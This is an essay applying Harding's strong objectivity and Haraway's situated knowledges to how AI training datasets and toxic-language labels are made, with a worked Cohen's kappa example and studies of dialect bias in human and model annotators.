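# Strong objectivity and AI datasets: do claims of neutrality hide values that a research community shares?

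## Strong objectivity, situated knowledges and how a dataset is made

Strong objectivity is a standard for research that the American philosopher Sandra Harding set out in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993). Researchers who follow it examine their shared beliefs as critically as they examine the thing they study, and they start from the lives of people their field has left out. Situated knowledge, a term that the historian of science Donna Haraway introduced in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), means knowledge made from a particular position by people who are accountable for that position. Harding and Haraway wrote about the natural and social sciences, and other researchers have since applied their ideas to artificial intelligence, including the datasets used to train AI systems.

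Machine learning engineers fit a model to the examples in a training dataset, then judge it by its score on further examples. Benchmarks pair a dataset of these further examples with a scoring rule, which lets engineers compare models. Many examples carry a label that the dataset's makers treat as correct, and the field calls such labels the ground truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to remote sensing, where it meant a measurement taken on the ground rather than inferred from an image taken at a distance. They argue that people make every ground truth, although the phrase suggests that they find it. If they are right, it matters which beliefs the makers shared, because nobody in a field is likely to question a belief that everybody in it holds.

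### The choices in making a dataset

A dataset starts with a task. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of criticisms of machine-learning data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) treat a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and an expected mapping between them. Somebody has to decide that the mapping exists and is worth learning. In 2020 the organisers of GermEval, a competition for systems that process German, asked entrants to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using only short answers the students had written. They assumed that a short answer carries enough information to predict an IQ score, and that an IQ score is worth knowing about a person. A good result would not have confirmed the second assumption, and might not have confirmed the first. In another case, a model trained to predict sexuality from photographs of faces appeared to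 succeed, but an audit traced its success to stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation.

The next step is to choose the categories. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, trained again and got 92%. The pixels don't determine which set is right, and someone choosing a rover's landing site might need a distinction that the broader set has lost. A widely used dataset of mushrooms has two classes, edible and poisonous, which its compiler took from a field guide. The compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is a sensible precaution for anyone about to eat a mushroom, but it introduces an error of unknown size for anyone who wants to learn how the two kinds differ, because the dataset doesn't record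 which mushrooms were doubtful.

Dataset makers also need material. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and one of the best-known benchmarks in computer vision, uses pictures that people posted to Flickr and other websites in the 2000s. It is a convenience sample and does not represent photographers in general. ImageNet is not unusual in this. Paullada and colleagues note that the images in object-recognition datasets come overwhelmingly from Western countries, and they quote a data scientist on how material gets chosen: "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

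An inclusion criterion, a rule or trained filter that decides what enters the dataset, can exclude good data as well as bad. For a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. They will have left out some recent craters because nobody had a picture of the ground beforehand. When the data describe people, a rule of this kind can remove a whole group. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences, reports a count in which 42% of experiments dropped minorities during preparation because their categories had too few members. There is a statistical case for doing so, since a handful of people supports few conclusions, but it still leaves those people out of the dataset. Preparation can also impose a limit that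 lasts for decades. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, shrank their images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 to suit the computers of the day, and anyone who uses a classifier trained on MNIST still has to shrink new images to match.

Annotators, the people or models that assign labels, then work from instructions. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries annotated ImageNet by confirming whether a given concept was present in an image. An annotator asked whether a picture contains a guitar will say yes even if the guitar hangs on a wall behind a singer. ImageNet allows one label per image, so "guitar" can end up as the correct answer for a picture of a singer. Increasingly, a model proposes the label and a person checks it. Munir and colleagues found repeated evidence that people are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree.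 They also describe workers who guess at the answer the client wants because they fear going unpaid. Their review covers papers that discuss annotation as a problem, so it probably reports more problems than a random sample of datasets would show.

When annotators disagree, dataset makers usually merge their answers by majority vote, and they have to choose how much agreement to require. One team rebuilt ImageNet by following the original procedure, with images from the same period, but the new dataset had different statistical properties. Paullada and colleagues report that most of the difference came from how the labels were merged, and that different agreement thresholds produced very different datasets.

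Later users depend on documentation to learn about any of this. Högberg and colleagues describe public MRI data whose makers processed the scans in ways they did not document. The processing made the problem artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. They find that even ImageNet's documentation explains too little about sampling, classes and labellers for an outsider to judge whether the dataset suits a given purpose.

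### The case for calling the result neutral

A dataset maker can grant all of this and still defend the result as neutral. On this view, a dataset is neutral if the choices made in building it serve accuracy and the result does not depend on who did the work.

When a dataset's makers write the labelling rules in advance, they tie each label to the example and leave little room for an annotator's mood or politics. With many annotators, individual oddities of judgement tend to cancel out, and it is hard to name a prejudice that 49,000 people in 167 countries share. Size also helps, since nobody hand-picked a million photographs to support a particular view. If the procedure is public, a rival who suspects bias can repeat it. The alternative may be worse. Munir and colleagues found that many AI teams resist more varied pools of annotators because they fear that subjective judgement will make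 their results impossible to reproduce. That fear is reasonable, because nobody can show that a model is wrong without some agreed answer.

The best evidence for the defence comes from models that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024, learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open collection to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971. If the labels had mainly expressed biologists' prejudices, AlphaFold's predictions would have failed when compared with structures measured in a laboratory. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) cites AlphaFold as an example of a ground truth that people had to manufacture through decades of careful conceptual work. The two readings are compatible, because a constructed ground truth can be excellent where it can be checked independently. No instrument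 can measure the offensiveness of a comment or the quality of a web page, so in those cases the defence has to rest on the rules, the numbers and the repeatability.

Högberg and colleagues consider several forms of this defence. One is that datasets simply represent natural facts; they reply that other choices would have produced a different ground truth. Another is that experts act as neutral sensors; they reply that radiologists disagree with one another, and that the same radiologist will read an image differently on another day. They add that more data would not remove the need for choices. These replies show that a dataset could have come out differently, but not that it is biased. Ordinary quality checks are also good at finding disagreement among radiologists. Harding built her argument for the harder case, in which nobody disagreed about a choice.

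### Weak and strong objectivity

In the 1970s and 1980s, feminist researchers found sexist assumptions in much published biology and social science, including work that met the standards of its field. One explanation was that the scientists had been careless, and that following their own methods more strictly would have removed the assumptions. Harding calls this view spontaneous feminist empiricism and accepts it as a partial explanation, but she argues that some of the assumptions would have remained even under the strictest use of the methods.

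When a second team repeats a study and gets a different result, the cause may be a dirty test tube or a faulty statistical practice, as Harding grants in a 2015 chapter that a journal reprinted as *Stronger Objectivity for Sciences From Below* (2019). It may also be a value or an interest that only one team brought to the work. Repetition is good at exposing such values because both teams observed the same thing, so the difference between them stands out. But if both teams hold the same belief, it affects both results in the same way, the results match, and everyone takes the match as confirmation. The method has no step at which the researchers would identify the belief, and it gives them no reason to seek out observers who lack it. They achieve what Harding calls weak objectivity, which is freedom from only those values on which accepted researchers happen to differ.

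Whether researchers notice the assumptions they share depends largely on who counts as an accepted researcher. Harding finds it implausible that they would notice sexist and racist assumptions in one another's work if their field has shut out all women and all African Americans and they all benefit from that arrangement, intentionally or not. The 2015 chapter adds that research communities attract people with similar values, and that training narrows the range further by teaching them practices that advance those values.

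The timing of checks also matters. Philosophers of science long separated the context of discovery, in which scientists pick a problem, frame hypotheses and define their key concepts, from the context of justification, in which they test the hypotheses. They applied the rules of method only to the testing. By then the concepts are in place, and a test can show whether a hypothesis holds but not whether its concepts were good ones. Dataset makers are in much the same position, because their quality checks begin once the annotators have a task, a list of categories and a guide. Two groups of annotators may agree perfectly on which of five terrain classes each pixel belongs to, but their agreement doesn't show whether there should be five.

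One of Harding's examples is "man the hunter". Anthropologists had described men's hunting as the daily source of sustenance in hunter-gatherer societies. By her account, people in these societies lived mostly on seeds, berries, greens, roots and the small mammals and birds that women caught, and the meat from men's hunting was an infrequent treat. In most of the fieldwork, male anthropologists had interviewed and observed men, who often knew little about what women did. More fieldwork of the same kind would have produced the same description. To correct it, somebody had to ask what people ate from day to day and who provided it, a question that could be answered with evidence.

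Harding therefore criticizes the usual standard, which she calls objectivism, on two grounds. Its followers search too narrowly, because they detect only the values on which they differ. Their goal is also too broad, because they promise to remove every social value from research. Harding considers this goal impossible, since history always shapes human thought. She also considers it misguided, because values differ in their effects on research, and she holds that values that advance democracy have systematically led to less partial and less distorted beliefs. Her support for that last claim is thinner than for the rest. She points to the successes of research that grew out of the women's movement, but successes selected afterwards cannot show how often politically motivated questions led nowhere.

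Harding's remedy is to start research from marginalised lives. She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and the places where bodies live, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women do it, the less it looks like work to those men. It comes to seem natural, as when sociobiologists claimed that altruistic behaviour is natural for females and unnatural for males. Anyone who starts from the women's day will ask why this work falls to them and what follows for the economy and the state. This starting point supplies problems and a research agenda but not the solutions, and the explanation may well lie in the conduct of policymakers at the centre. In this tradition, a standpoint is a critical view of society that people work out from such a beginning. Members of a group do not acquire it automatically, and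 non-members can reach it. Harding observes that Hegel was not a slave but still saw that the slave's activities reveal more about slavery than the master's do. Starting in the right place does not make a claim true, and in the 2015 chapter she writes that standpoint claims are as open to correction as any others. She also warns against settling for mere variety among the people in the laboratory. For a dataset, her advice would be to start with the questions of people whom the labels describe, or whose writing a filter removes, and to work back from there to the categories.

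The second part of the remedy is strong reflexivity. Reflexivity means examining how one's own position shapes one's work, and a researcher can practise it alone. In the strong form, a research community also studies itself, and explains its own beliefs by the same kinds of social causes it would look for in anyone else's. Harding lists the points at which beliefs common to a whole culture enter as if they were evidence: the selection of problems, the forming of hypotheses, the design of research, the collection of data, the sorting and interpretation of data, the decision to stop and the reporting of results. These points closely match the stages of building a dataset. She adds that a maximally critical study of this kind is possible only from the perspective of those whom the community has marginalised. This claim is much stronger than advice to consult outsiders, and other philosophers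 who want to improve objectivity, including Helen Longino, do not build on it.

Harding wants more objectivity and rejects some feminists' proposal to give the idea up. She objects to the conventional conception because she thinks it is not rigorous enough. She keeps its core, which is fairness to the evidence, to one's critics and to the most severe criticism one can imagine. Feminist and sexist accounts of the same facts usually contradict each other, she writes, much as a flat earth contradicts a round one, and they cannot both be right. She also rejects a milder reform, in which scientists would extend their methods to the choice of problems and concepts but keep value-neutrality as the aim. She thinks it would again suggest that the best results have no social causes, only nature's impression on a well-polished mind. The 2015 chapter concedes that social features will be harder to spot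 in physics and chemistry than in the study of human relations. This fits the contrast between protein structures and offensive comments.

### The god trick and partial perspective

Haraway's essay began as a commentary on an earlier book by Harding. In it she argues against two groups. The first claims to see everything from no position at all, which she calls the god trick. The second, the more radical scholars of science in her own circle, sees scientific claims as only moves in a contest for power. She had sympathised with this second group but grew uneasy, because if all accounts of the world are only rhetoric, feminists have no better account to offer. She wants to admit that all knowledge has a history and still insist on faithful accounts of a real world.

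Haraway resolves this problem by considering eyesight. Every eye belongs to a body and works in a particular way, although people often use vision as an image of detached knowledge. An insect's compound eye, a dog's eye with few colour cells and a spy satellite's camera each organise the world differently, and none of them passively records what is there. Magazine pictures of the outer planets look like snapshots, but technicians have assembled them from digital signals. A viewer who knows how such a picture was made can tell what it is good for. Haraway therefore argues that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". The benefit comes from knowing a claim's origin, not from partiality itself, because someone can then be held accountable for the claim and others can work out where it stops being reliable. Högberg and her co-authors reach a similar position for machine learning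 when they propose the term "situated reliability", meaning that a ground truth is reliable for a given context and not in general.

Haraway also rejects relativism, the view that every position is as good as every other, calling it the mirror twin of the god trick. Someone who claims to stand everywhere equally is as hard to hold to account as someone who claims to stand nowhere. She also objects to wholes built by adding up parts, an objection that bears on defending a dataset by how many people labelled it. Workers in 167 countries vote from different circumstances, but once the dataset's makers have merged the votes into a single label and discarded the rest, the label has no location that anyone could examine, and it looks like a view from nowhere.

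She thinks there is good reason to trust the view from below, because people whom the powerful have overlooked are more likely to see through claims to see everything. But she warns that the standpoints of the subjugated are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as any others. Seeing from below takes skill even for those who live there, so being a woman or a colonised person is not enough to make someone see critically. People with more power may also romanticise the view from below or claim it as their own.

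Harding and Haraway agree on much of this. Harding opens her 1993 essay with a line of Haraway's and borrows her phrase "the god trick". They disagree about how far one can predict where good questions will come from. Harding credits social liberation movements with improving science and turns this into a rule of method. Haraway wishes Harding had remembered that social and scientific revolutions have not always liberated anyone, and mentions military science. She holds that there is no single feminist standpoint and that nobody can know beforehand which points of view will prove most valuable. Harding also denies that there is one typical woman's life to start from, so they disagree less than it seems, but the difference still affects how a dataset is made. A dataset maker who follows Harding looks for particular people outside the field and uses their questions to challenge the categories.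 One who follows Haraway might keep the categories, state whose they are and stop claiming that they hold everywhere.

### An early application to AI

Alison Adam brought feminist criticism of this kind to artificial intelligence in her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, which Keyes and Creel (2022) revisit in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*. One of her two main targets was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat founded in 1984 to "codify human common sense", as Pedwell (2024) puts it in *The Intuitive and the Counter-Intuitive*. Engineers entered facts one by one, aiming to capture what they called consensus reality, the things we assume everyone else knows. One entry stated that a driver in America in the mid or late twentieth century is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than 5 miles an hour over the limit. The engineers tagged this as knowledge rather than belief. Adam objected that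 the chance of a ticket may also depend on the type of car and the driver's age, race and gender, and that the entry looked uncontroversial only to the mostly white, middle-class, male professionals who had written it. The builders had partly acknowledged this by naming part of their system TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. Adam and Furnival, in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, wrote that AI systems can appear "perspectiveless" when their makers ignore the role of subjectivity, and Sherron (2000), in *Constructing Common Sense*, held that Cyc's background beliefs are especially harmful because the builders cannot see them. The criticism rests on a reading of the entries and on who wrote them, and a second set of entries by different people would have made it stronger. Most engineers no longer type in facts, but Keyes and Creel argue that the problem carries over to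 machine learning, because models learn from Flickr, Wikipedia and crawls of the web, each of which has its own partial cultural frame.

### A working test

Almost every choice in the making of a dataset could have gone another way, so that fact alone is too weak a sign of a hidden value. Four conditions together pick out what Harding had in mind, a shared assumption:

1. It is shared. Nearly everyone who makes, reviews and uses such datasets holds it. If rival teams choose differently, ordinary comparison will expose the choice.
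2. It is unstated. The makers do not present it as a choice, either in the instructions or in the documentation.
3. The evidence does not force it. A competent person with the same material could reasonably have decided otherwise.
4. It changes the data. A different decision would alter which items get in, which labels they carry or how models score.

Several of the examples above don't meet all four conditions. MNIST's small images changed the data a great deal, but its makers said what they had done, and they did it because of the computers they had. The team that mapped Mars tried two sets of terrain classes and reported both, so its choice was neither shared nor unstated. Cyc's entry on speeding comes closer. Its builders agreed on it, filed it as knowledge and entered it as a fact, although someone with other experiences of the police might have written it differently. "Man the hunter",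 as Harding describes it, meets all four conditions.

The conditions also need different evidence. A researcher can check the fourth by making the choice differently and comparing the two datasets, as the team that rebuilt ImageNet did with agreement thresholds. Reading the instructions and the published papers may be enough to check the second. The third requires a real alternative that a competent person would defend. The first is the hardest to check, because a researcher inside the field who looks for a belief that everyone holds probably holds it too.

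An assumption that meets all four conditions may still be true, and it need not be political. It may be an epistemic value, such as a preference for accuracy or simplicity, which researchers hold because they think it serves truth. Structural biologists presumably share many unstated beliefs too. If those beliefs lead to wrong protein structures, later measurements have a fair chance of exposing them, but most makers of labelled text and images have no comparable measurements to check their assumptions.

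## Toxic-language labels and what annotator agreement misses

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, and engineers need datasets of posts labelled "hateful", "offensive" or "none" to build them. Because dataset makers have nothing to measure the labels against, they ask several people to label the same post and check how often the labels match. This check catches many faults, but it cannot detect a mistake that all the annotators make, because it only compares them with one another.

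### How toxic-language datasets get their labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes two widely used collections of tweets that show the usual procedure. For the first, Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2017) started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers sorted each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. For the second, Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues (2018) had five crowdworkers label each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none. When Sap and colleagues used the first dataset, they took the majority answer as each tweet's label and discarded ties.

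High agreement looks like a sign of quality because when two people give the same answer without seeing each other's, the obvious explanation is the post itself. Dataset makers therefore use agreement to manage workers as well as to merge their answers. In a labelling task of their own, Sap and colleagues warned workers that they might get less work in future if their answers tended to be very different from what the researchers were looking for.

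Researchers can also use annotator agreement to choose which posts to test. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and ran some of their tests only on posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Auditors who accuse a company of errors have good reason to want undisputed labels, but this rule excludes any post that a few annotators understood differently from the rest.

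### Cohen's kappa and a worked example

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each flagged a random tenth of all posts would still agree on 82% of them, mostly by both leaving a post alone. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts that two annotators labeled the same way, and p_e is the share they would have labeled the same way if each had flagged as many posts as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every post and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

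Suppose 1,000 posts include 100 abusive ones and another 100 that use an in-group word harmlessly, as friends might use a reclaimed insult. Annotator C knows this use of the word, but annotators A and B don't. Each annotator also flags 10 other posts by mistake, and no two flag the same ones.

| Posts | Number | A flags | B flags | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
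| In-group word, harmless | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Everything else | 800 | 10 | 10 others | 10 others again |

Annotators A and B each flag 210 of 1,000 posts. They agree on flagging 200 and passing 780, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.98. By chance they would both flag 0.21 × 0.21 of the posts and both pass 0.79 × 0.79, so their expected agreement, p_e, is 0.668. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.94, which is excellent.

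C flags 110 posts. A and C both flag the 100 abusive posts and both pass 780, so p_o is 0.88. Their p_e is 0.21 × 0.11 + 0.79 × 0.89, or 0.726, so kappa is 0.56. Kappa for B and C is also 0.56. A manager doing routine quality control would see one pair at 0.94 and two at 0.56, conclude that C was the problem, and drop C.

Keeping C would not change the labels. A majority vote removes all the stray flags, because only one person raised each of them, but it labels all 100 harmless posts with the in-group word as abusive. Half of the flagged posts in the finished dataset are therefore harmless. If the majority labels are treated as ground truth, A and B are 99% accurate and C is 89% accurate.

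This example illustrates Harding's argument about weak objectivity. Comparing the annotators removes all the stray flags because they are individual quirks. But A and B share their misreading of the word, so the comparison confirms it. C's answers are the only evidence against the misreading, and the quality check counts them as errors.

Adding more annotators per post from the same pool makes this worse. Suppose one person in ten in the pool knows the in-group use. If three people label each post, those who know that use will form a majority on about 3% of the posts that contain the word. With five labelers, the figure drops to just under 1%.

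However, kappa does not show which annotators are right. Suppose annotator D also knows the word, and flags the 100 abusive posts and 10 strays that nobody else flagged. C and D have a kappa of 0.90 with each other, so a manager with a pool of people like them would be just as confident, and would drop A. The scores would also be the same if the word were a hurtful insult, and C had stopped noticing the harm after spending time on a forum where everybody uses it as a joke. The example stipulates that the 100 posts containing the word are harmless, but a real dataset maker would have to find out how people use the word and how those it refers to take it.

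### African American English in hate-speech labels

Sap and colleagues investigated whether something similar had happened with African American English, a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. These estimates correlated with the label "offensive" in the first dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35), and no single word explained either correlation.

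They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The first wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this disparity. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because so many of the dialect tweets in its data were labelled "offensive" that predicting that label was usually correct. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers gave their "offensive" or "abusive" label to tweets in African American English more than twice as often as to tweets in White-aligned English.

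The correlations alone don't prove that annotators misread anything. Searching for terms from a list of slurs may have produced an unusual sample of dialect tweets. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this requires a deep understanding of the norms involved.

The experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty because it holds the tweets constant. Three separate groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 1,351 tweets, with five people from each group labelling every tweet. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the likely race of its author. For tweets in African American English, workers in the first group judged that the tweet could be offensive to someone in 42.5% of their answers. The share was 33.1% among workers who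 saw the likely dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race. Workers were also asked whether the tweet offended them personally. The shares were then 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0%, and only the drop in the race group was statistically significant.

The text of a tweet therefore didn't determine its label. Collecting labels from the text alone relies on the assumption that words are equally offensive whoever writes them, and two teams with different procedures had produced datasets skewed in the same direction. This nearly meets the previous section's definition of a shared assumption. The evidence is strongest for the claims that another choice was reasonable and that it would have changed the data. It is weaker on what the original annotators believed, because nobody asked them.

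The experiment also has a flaw, because workers in the second and third groups received more than a fact about the tweet. Their instructions added that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the race version included sample answers that marked several such sentences as harmless. Some workers may simply have followed these instructions. Sap and colleagues mention that workers may also have avoided answers that could make them seem prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know and are told, but it doesn't establish which labels are correct. Projects such as *ModelCitizens* (2025) approach that question by asking members of the groups concerned.

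Agreement in this experiment was modest. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone (κ = 0.48) and 74% of the time on whether it offended them (κ = 0.30). So annotators can disagree a great deal about individual tweets and still share a tendency in how they rate a dialect, and a majority vote will preserve that tendency while settling the disagreements.

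### Labels without their context

*Disembodied Machine Learning* (Waseem, Lulz and colleagues, 2021) uses Haraway's idea of the god trick to explain how labels come to look universal. A person writes something to somebody in a particular setting. A dataset maker copies the text without the setting and gives it to annotators, who may not know what the labels are for. Most methods for training and testing models then assume that each text has one correct "gold" label. As a result, a judgment that particular people made with limited information looks like a property of the text.

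Waseem and colleagues' main example is the n-word. Someone who considers only its use as an insult is describing how the word looks from outside the communities that have given it other meanings, though the description seems like a general fact. Waseem and colleagues repeat an earlier argument that Davidson's dataset reflects a white view of respectability, and that its annotators therefore put almost every tweet containing the word in one of the offensive classes. Working conditions make such misreadings more likely. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023), in *A toolkit of dilemmas*, describe labelling as precarious work to a deadline, often by people who don't know the social background of the data. Many also follow definitions that a client has fixed in advance.

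The argument also applies to tasks that look purely technical. For text simplification, annotators mark which words are difficult, and the majority answer becomes the label. But a language learner and a dyslexic reader may struggle with different words, so there may be no single right answer. The standard word classes for English, from the Penn Treebank collection, rest on a linguistic theory based on particular kinds of English, and they fit slang and other varieties less well.

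Waseem and colleagues conclude that adding more data won't help unless somebody asks whose perspective it contains, and that methods for removing bias correct only a fraction of it. The worked example supports the first point, since more annotators like A and B would only have strengthened the wrong label. Waseem and colleagues also call the quest for objectivity redundant, which goes too far. If no label could be better than another, we couldn't call the majority's reading of the in-group word a mistake. Haraway rejected that kind of relativism, and Harding wanted more objectivity. Dataset makers can also restore some of the missing context. When Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect, the labels changed.

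### Dialect and moderation models since 2025

Models trained on older labels are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released for a competition. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 on 10,000 in standard American English. Ghimire treated all the tweets as harmless without having anyone read them, so the gap may partly reflect real differences in content.

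Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. They found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "gay" or "black". They then read a sample of 928 harmless posts that the services had flagged. Dialect explained 1% to 7% of these errors, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs explained up to 10%. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 6% to 27%.

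The small share for dialect is less reassuring than it looks, because this kind of audit relies on the labels in its datasets. If annotators had wrongly labelled a dialect post as hateful and a service flagged it, the audit would count this as correct. There is some sign of such mistakes. When Hartmann and colleagues read posts that the services had supposedly missed, they judged that between 7% and 12% were not hateful.

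The open models that screen what people ask chatbots have a similar problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding (Nicola, not Sandra) and Kingston (2026) tested three of these guard models, all released in 2025, on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that includes harmless ones that resemble hate speech. The models flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless English sentences, and the smallest model flagged 52% of those with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues have ties to a company that builds safety systems, and they acknowledge that the test falls outside the models' intended task, which is to judge requests under a broad safety policy.

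Their results for French show how uncertain the ground truth can be. Native speakers who labelled the French test sentences called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful, although the experts who wrote those sentences had labelled them harmless. All three guard models did at least as well as the native speakers when measured against the experts' labels. Whether that is a success for the models depends on who was right, the experts or the other native speakers, and the scores don't show this.

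The results are most mixed in a study of filters for image generators, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to translate prompts from standard American English into five other varieties. An open filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless originals, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Random typos changed a language model's internal representation of the text about as much as translation did, but they had almost no effect on the rate of false alarms, so the filter was reacting to something more specific than unfamiliar spelling. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught only 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English and about 3 percentage points fewer in African American English.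 Current filters are therefore not all harsher on African American English.

The same researchers found that the gap in false alarms depended on the training data. When they trained a filter on standard English alone, its false-alarm rate on the other varieties differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When just 1% of the examples came from the other varieties, the gap shrank to about a tenth of a point. This suggests that part of the problem is missing data, which is easy to fix. But each translated prompt had kept the label of its original, so no annotator could have misread the dialect. If people like A and B had labelled the extra examples, the filter would have learned their mistake. No native speakers checked the translations, either.

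### When the annotators are models

Dataset makers increasingly use language models as annotators, because models are fast and cheap. When several models label the same post, they can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone is not a good reason to trust the label. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, and found that 18 rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard American English. The average gap in toxicity ratings was small (0.091). The gap was much larger for professional tone (0.774), which all 19 models rated lower in African American English.

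Shared errors are easier to count on multiple-choice exams than in toxicity labeling, because toxicity has no answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

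Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a formula of the same form as Cohen's kappa. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the formula sets the agreement expected by chance according to the two models' accuracy. Across 130 models, agreement beyond that level increased with the models' ability.

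Some of this overlap may come from the tests themselves. When an answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong, and some wrong options are more plausible than others. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained the trend and found that they made little difference. Both studies used exam questions rather than toxicity ratings, and their models are now well behind the best. But if the trend has continued, today's models are more alike in their mistakes than the ones in these studies.

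A group of annotators can agree more often than another and still produce worse labels. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68% of posts, and the majority will be right on about 90%. If all three are instead copies of one annotator who is right 80% of the time, agreement rises to 100%, but the majority is right on only 80%. Agreement is good evidence for a label only if the annotators would probably have disagreed had the label been wrong. Models that have learned from much the same text may well agree even when the label is wrong.

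The same problem affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of other models without an answer key, and each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim, Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues warn that a jury of several models may amplify biases the models share. A dataset maker who replaces a crowd of people with a panel of models may therefore get more agreement from fewer independent judgments.

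### What agreement does catch

Agreement is still worth measuring because it can expose careless work. In the earlier example, an annotator who is paid by the post and never flags anything would still match A on 79% of the posts, which might pass as acceptable work, but their kappa would be exactly 0. An annotator who clicked at random would also score about 0. A dataset maker who didn't check agreement would pay for these labels and train a model on them.

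Measuring agreement also exposes vague instructions. To explain the moderation services' errors, two members of Hartmann's team sorted them into types such as "counter-speech" and "reclaimed slur". They coded a tenth of the sample together and another tenth separately, then used their disagreements to sharpen the definitions. On a further tenth they reached kappas of 0.61 and 0.59, which they describe as substantial, and then they divided up the rest. If two careful people with the same guide cannot reproduce each other's labels, the category probably isn't clear enough for a model to learn. The kappas don't reflect all of the coders' doubt, because the calculation left out every post that one of them had marked "unsure".

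Annotators who disagree with the others don't always know something the others have missed. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study that also measured how far annotators held racist beliefs. Annotators with higher scores were more likely to label African American English as toxic and less likely to label language that attacked Black people as toxic. Dataset makers have good reason not to let such annotators decide the labels, and a low kappa may be the first sign of a problem.

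Annotators who disagree for different reasons can get the same score. Suppose annotator E is tired, misses a random half of the 200 posts that A and B both flag, and flags 10 others. E's kappa with A is 0.56, the same as C's. The difference is visible only in the posts. E misses all sorts of posts, while nearly all of C's disagreements with A involve a single word. A manager who read the disputed posts before dropping anyone would soon notice this and could ask C what the word means. That would take an afternoon, but it only works if the pool includes someone like C.

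## Re-labelling datasets with people from outside the field

A manager can settle what a disputed word means by asking an annotator who understands it, but if everyone in the pool misreads the word, somebody has to bring in other people. Researchers can do this as an experiment by giving the same items and question to annotators with other backgrounds and seeing whether the labels change. If Harding's argument is right, the labels should change wherever the original ones depended on an assumption that the new annotators don't hold.

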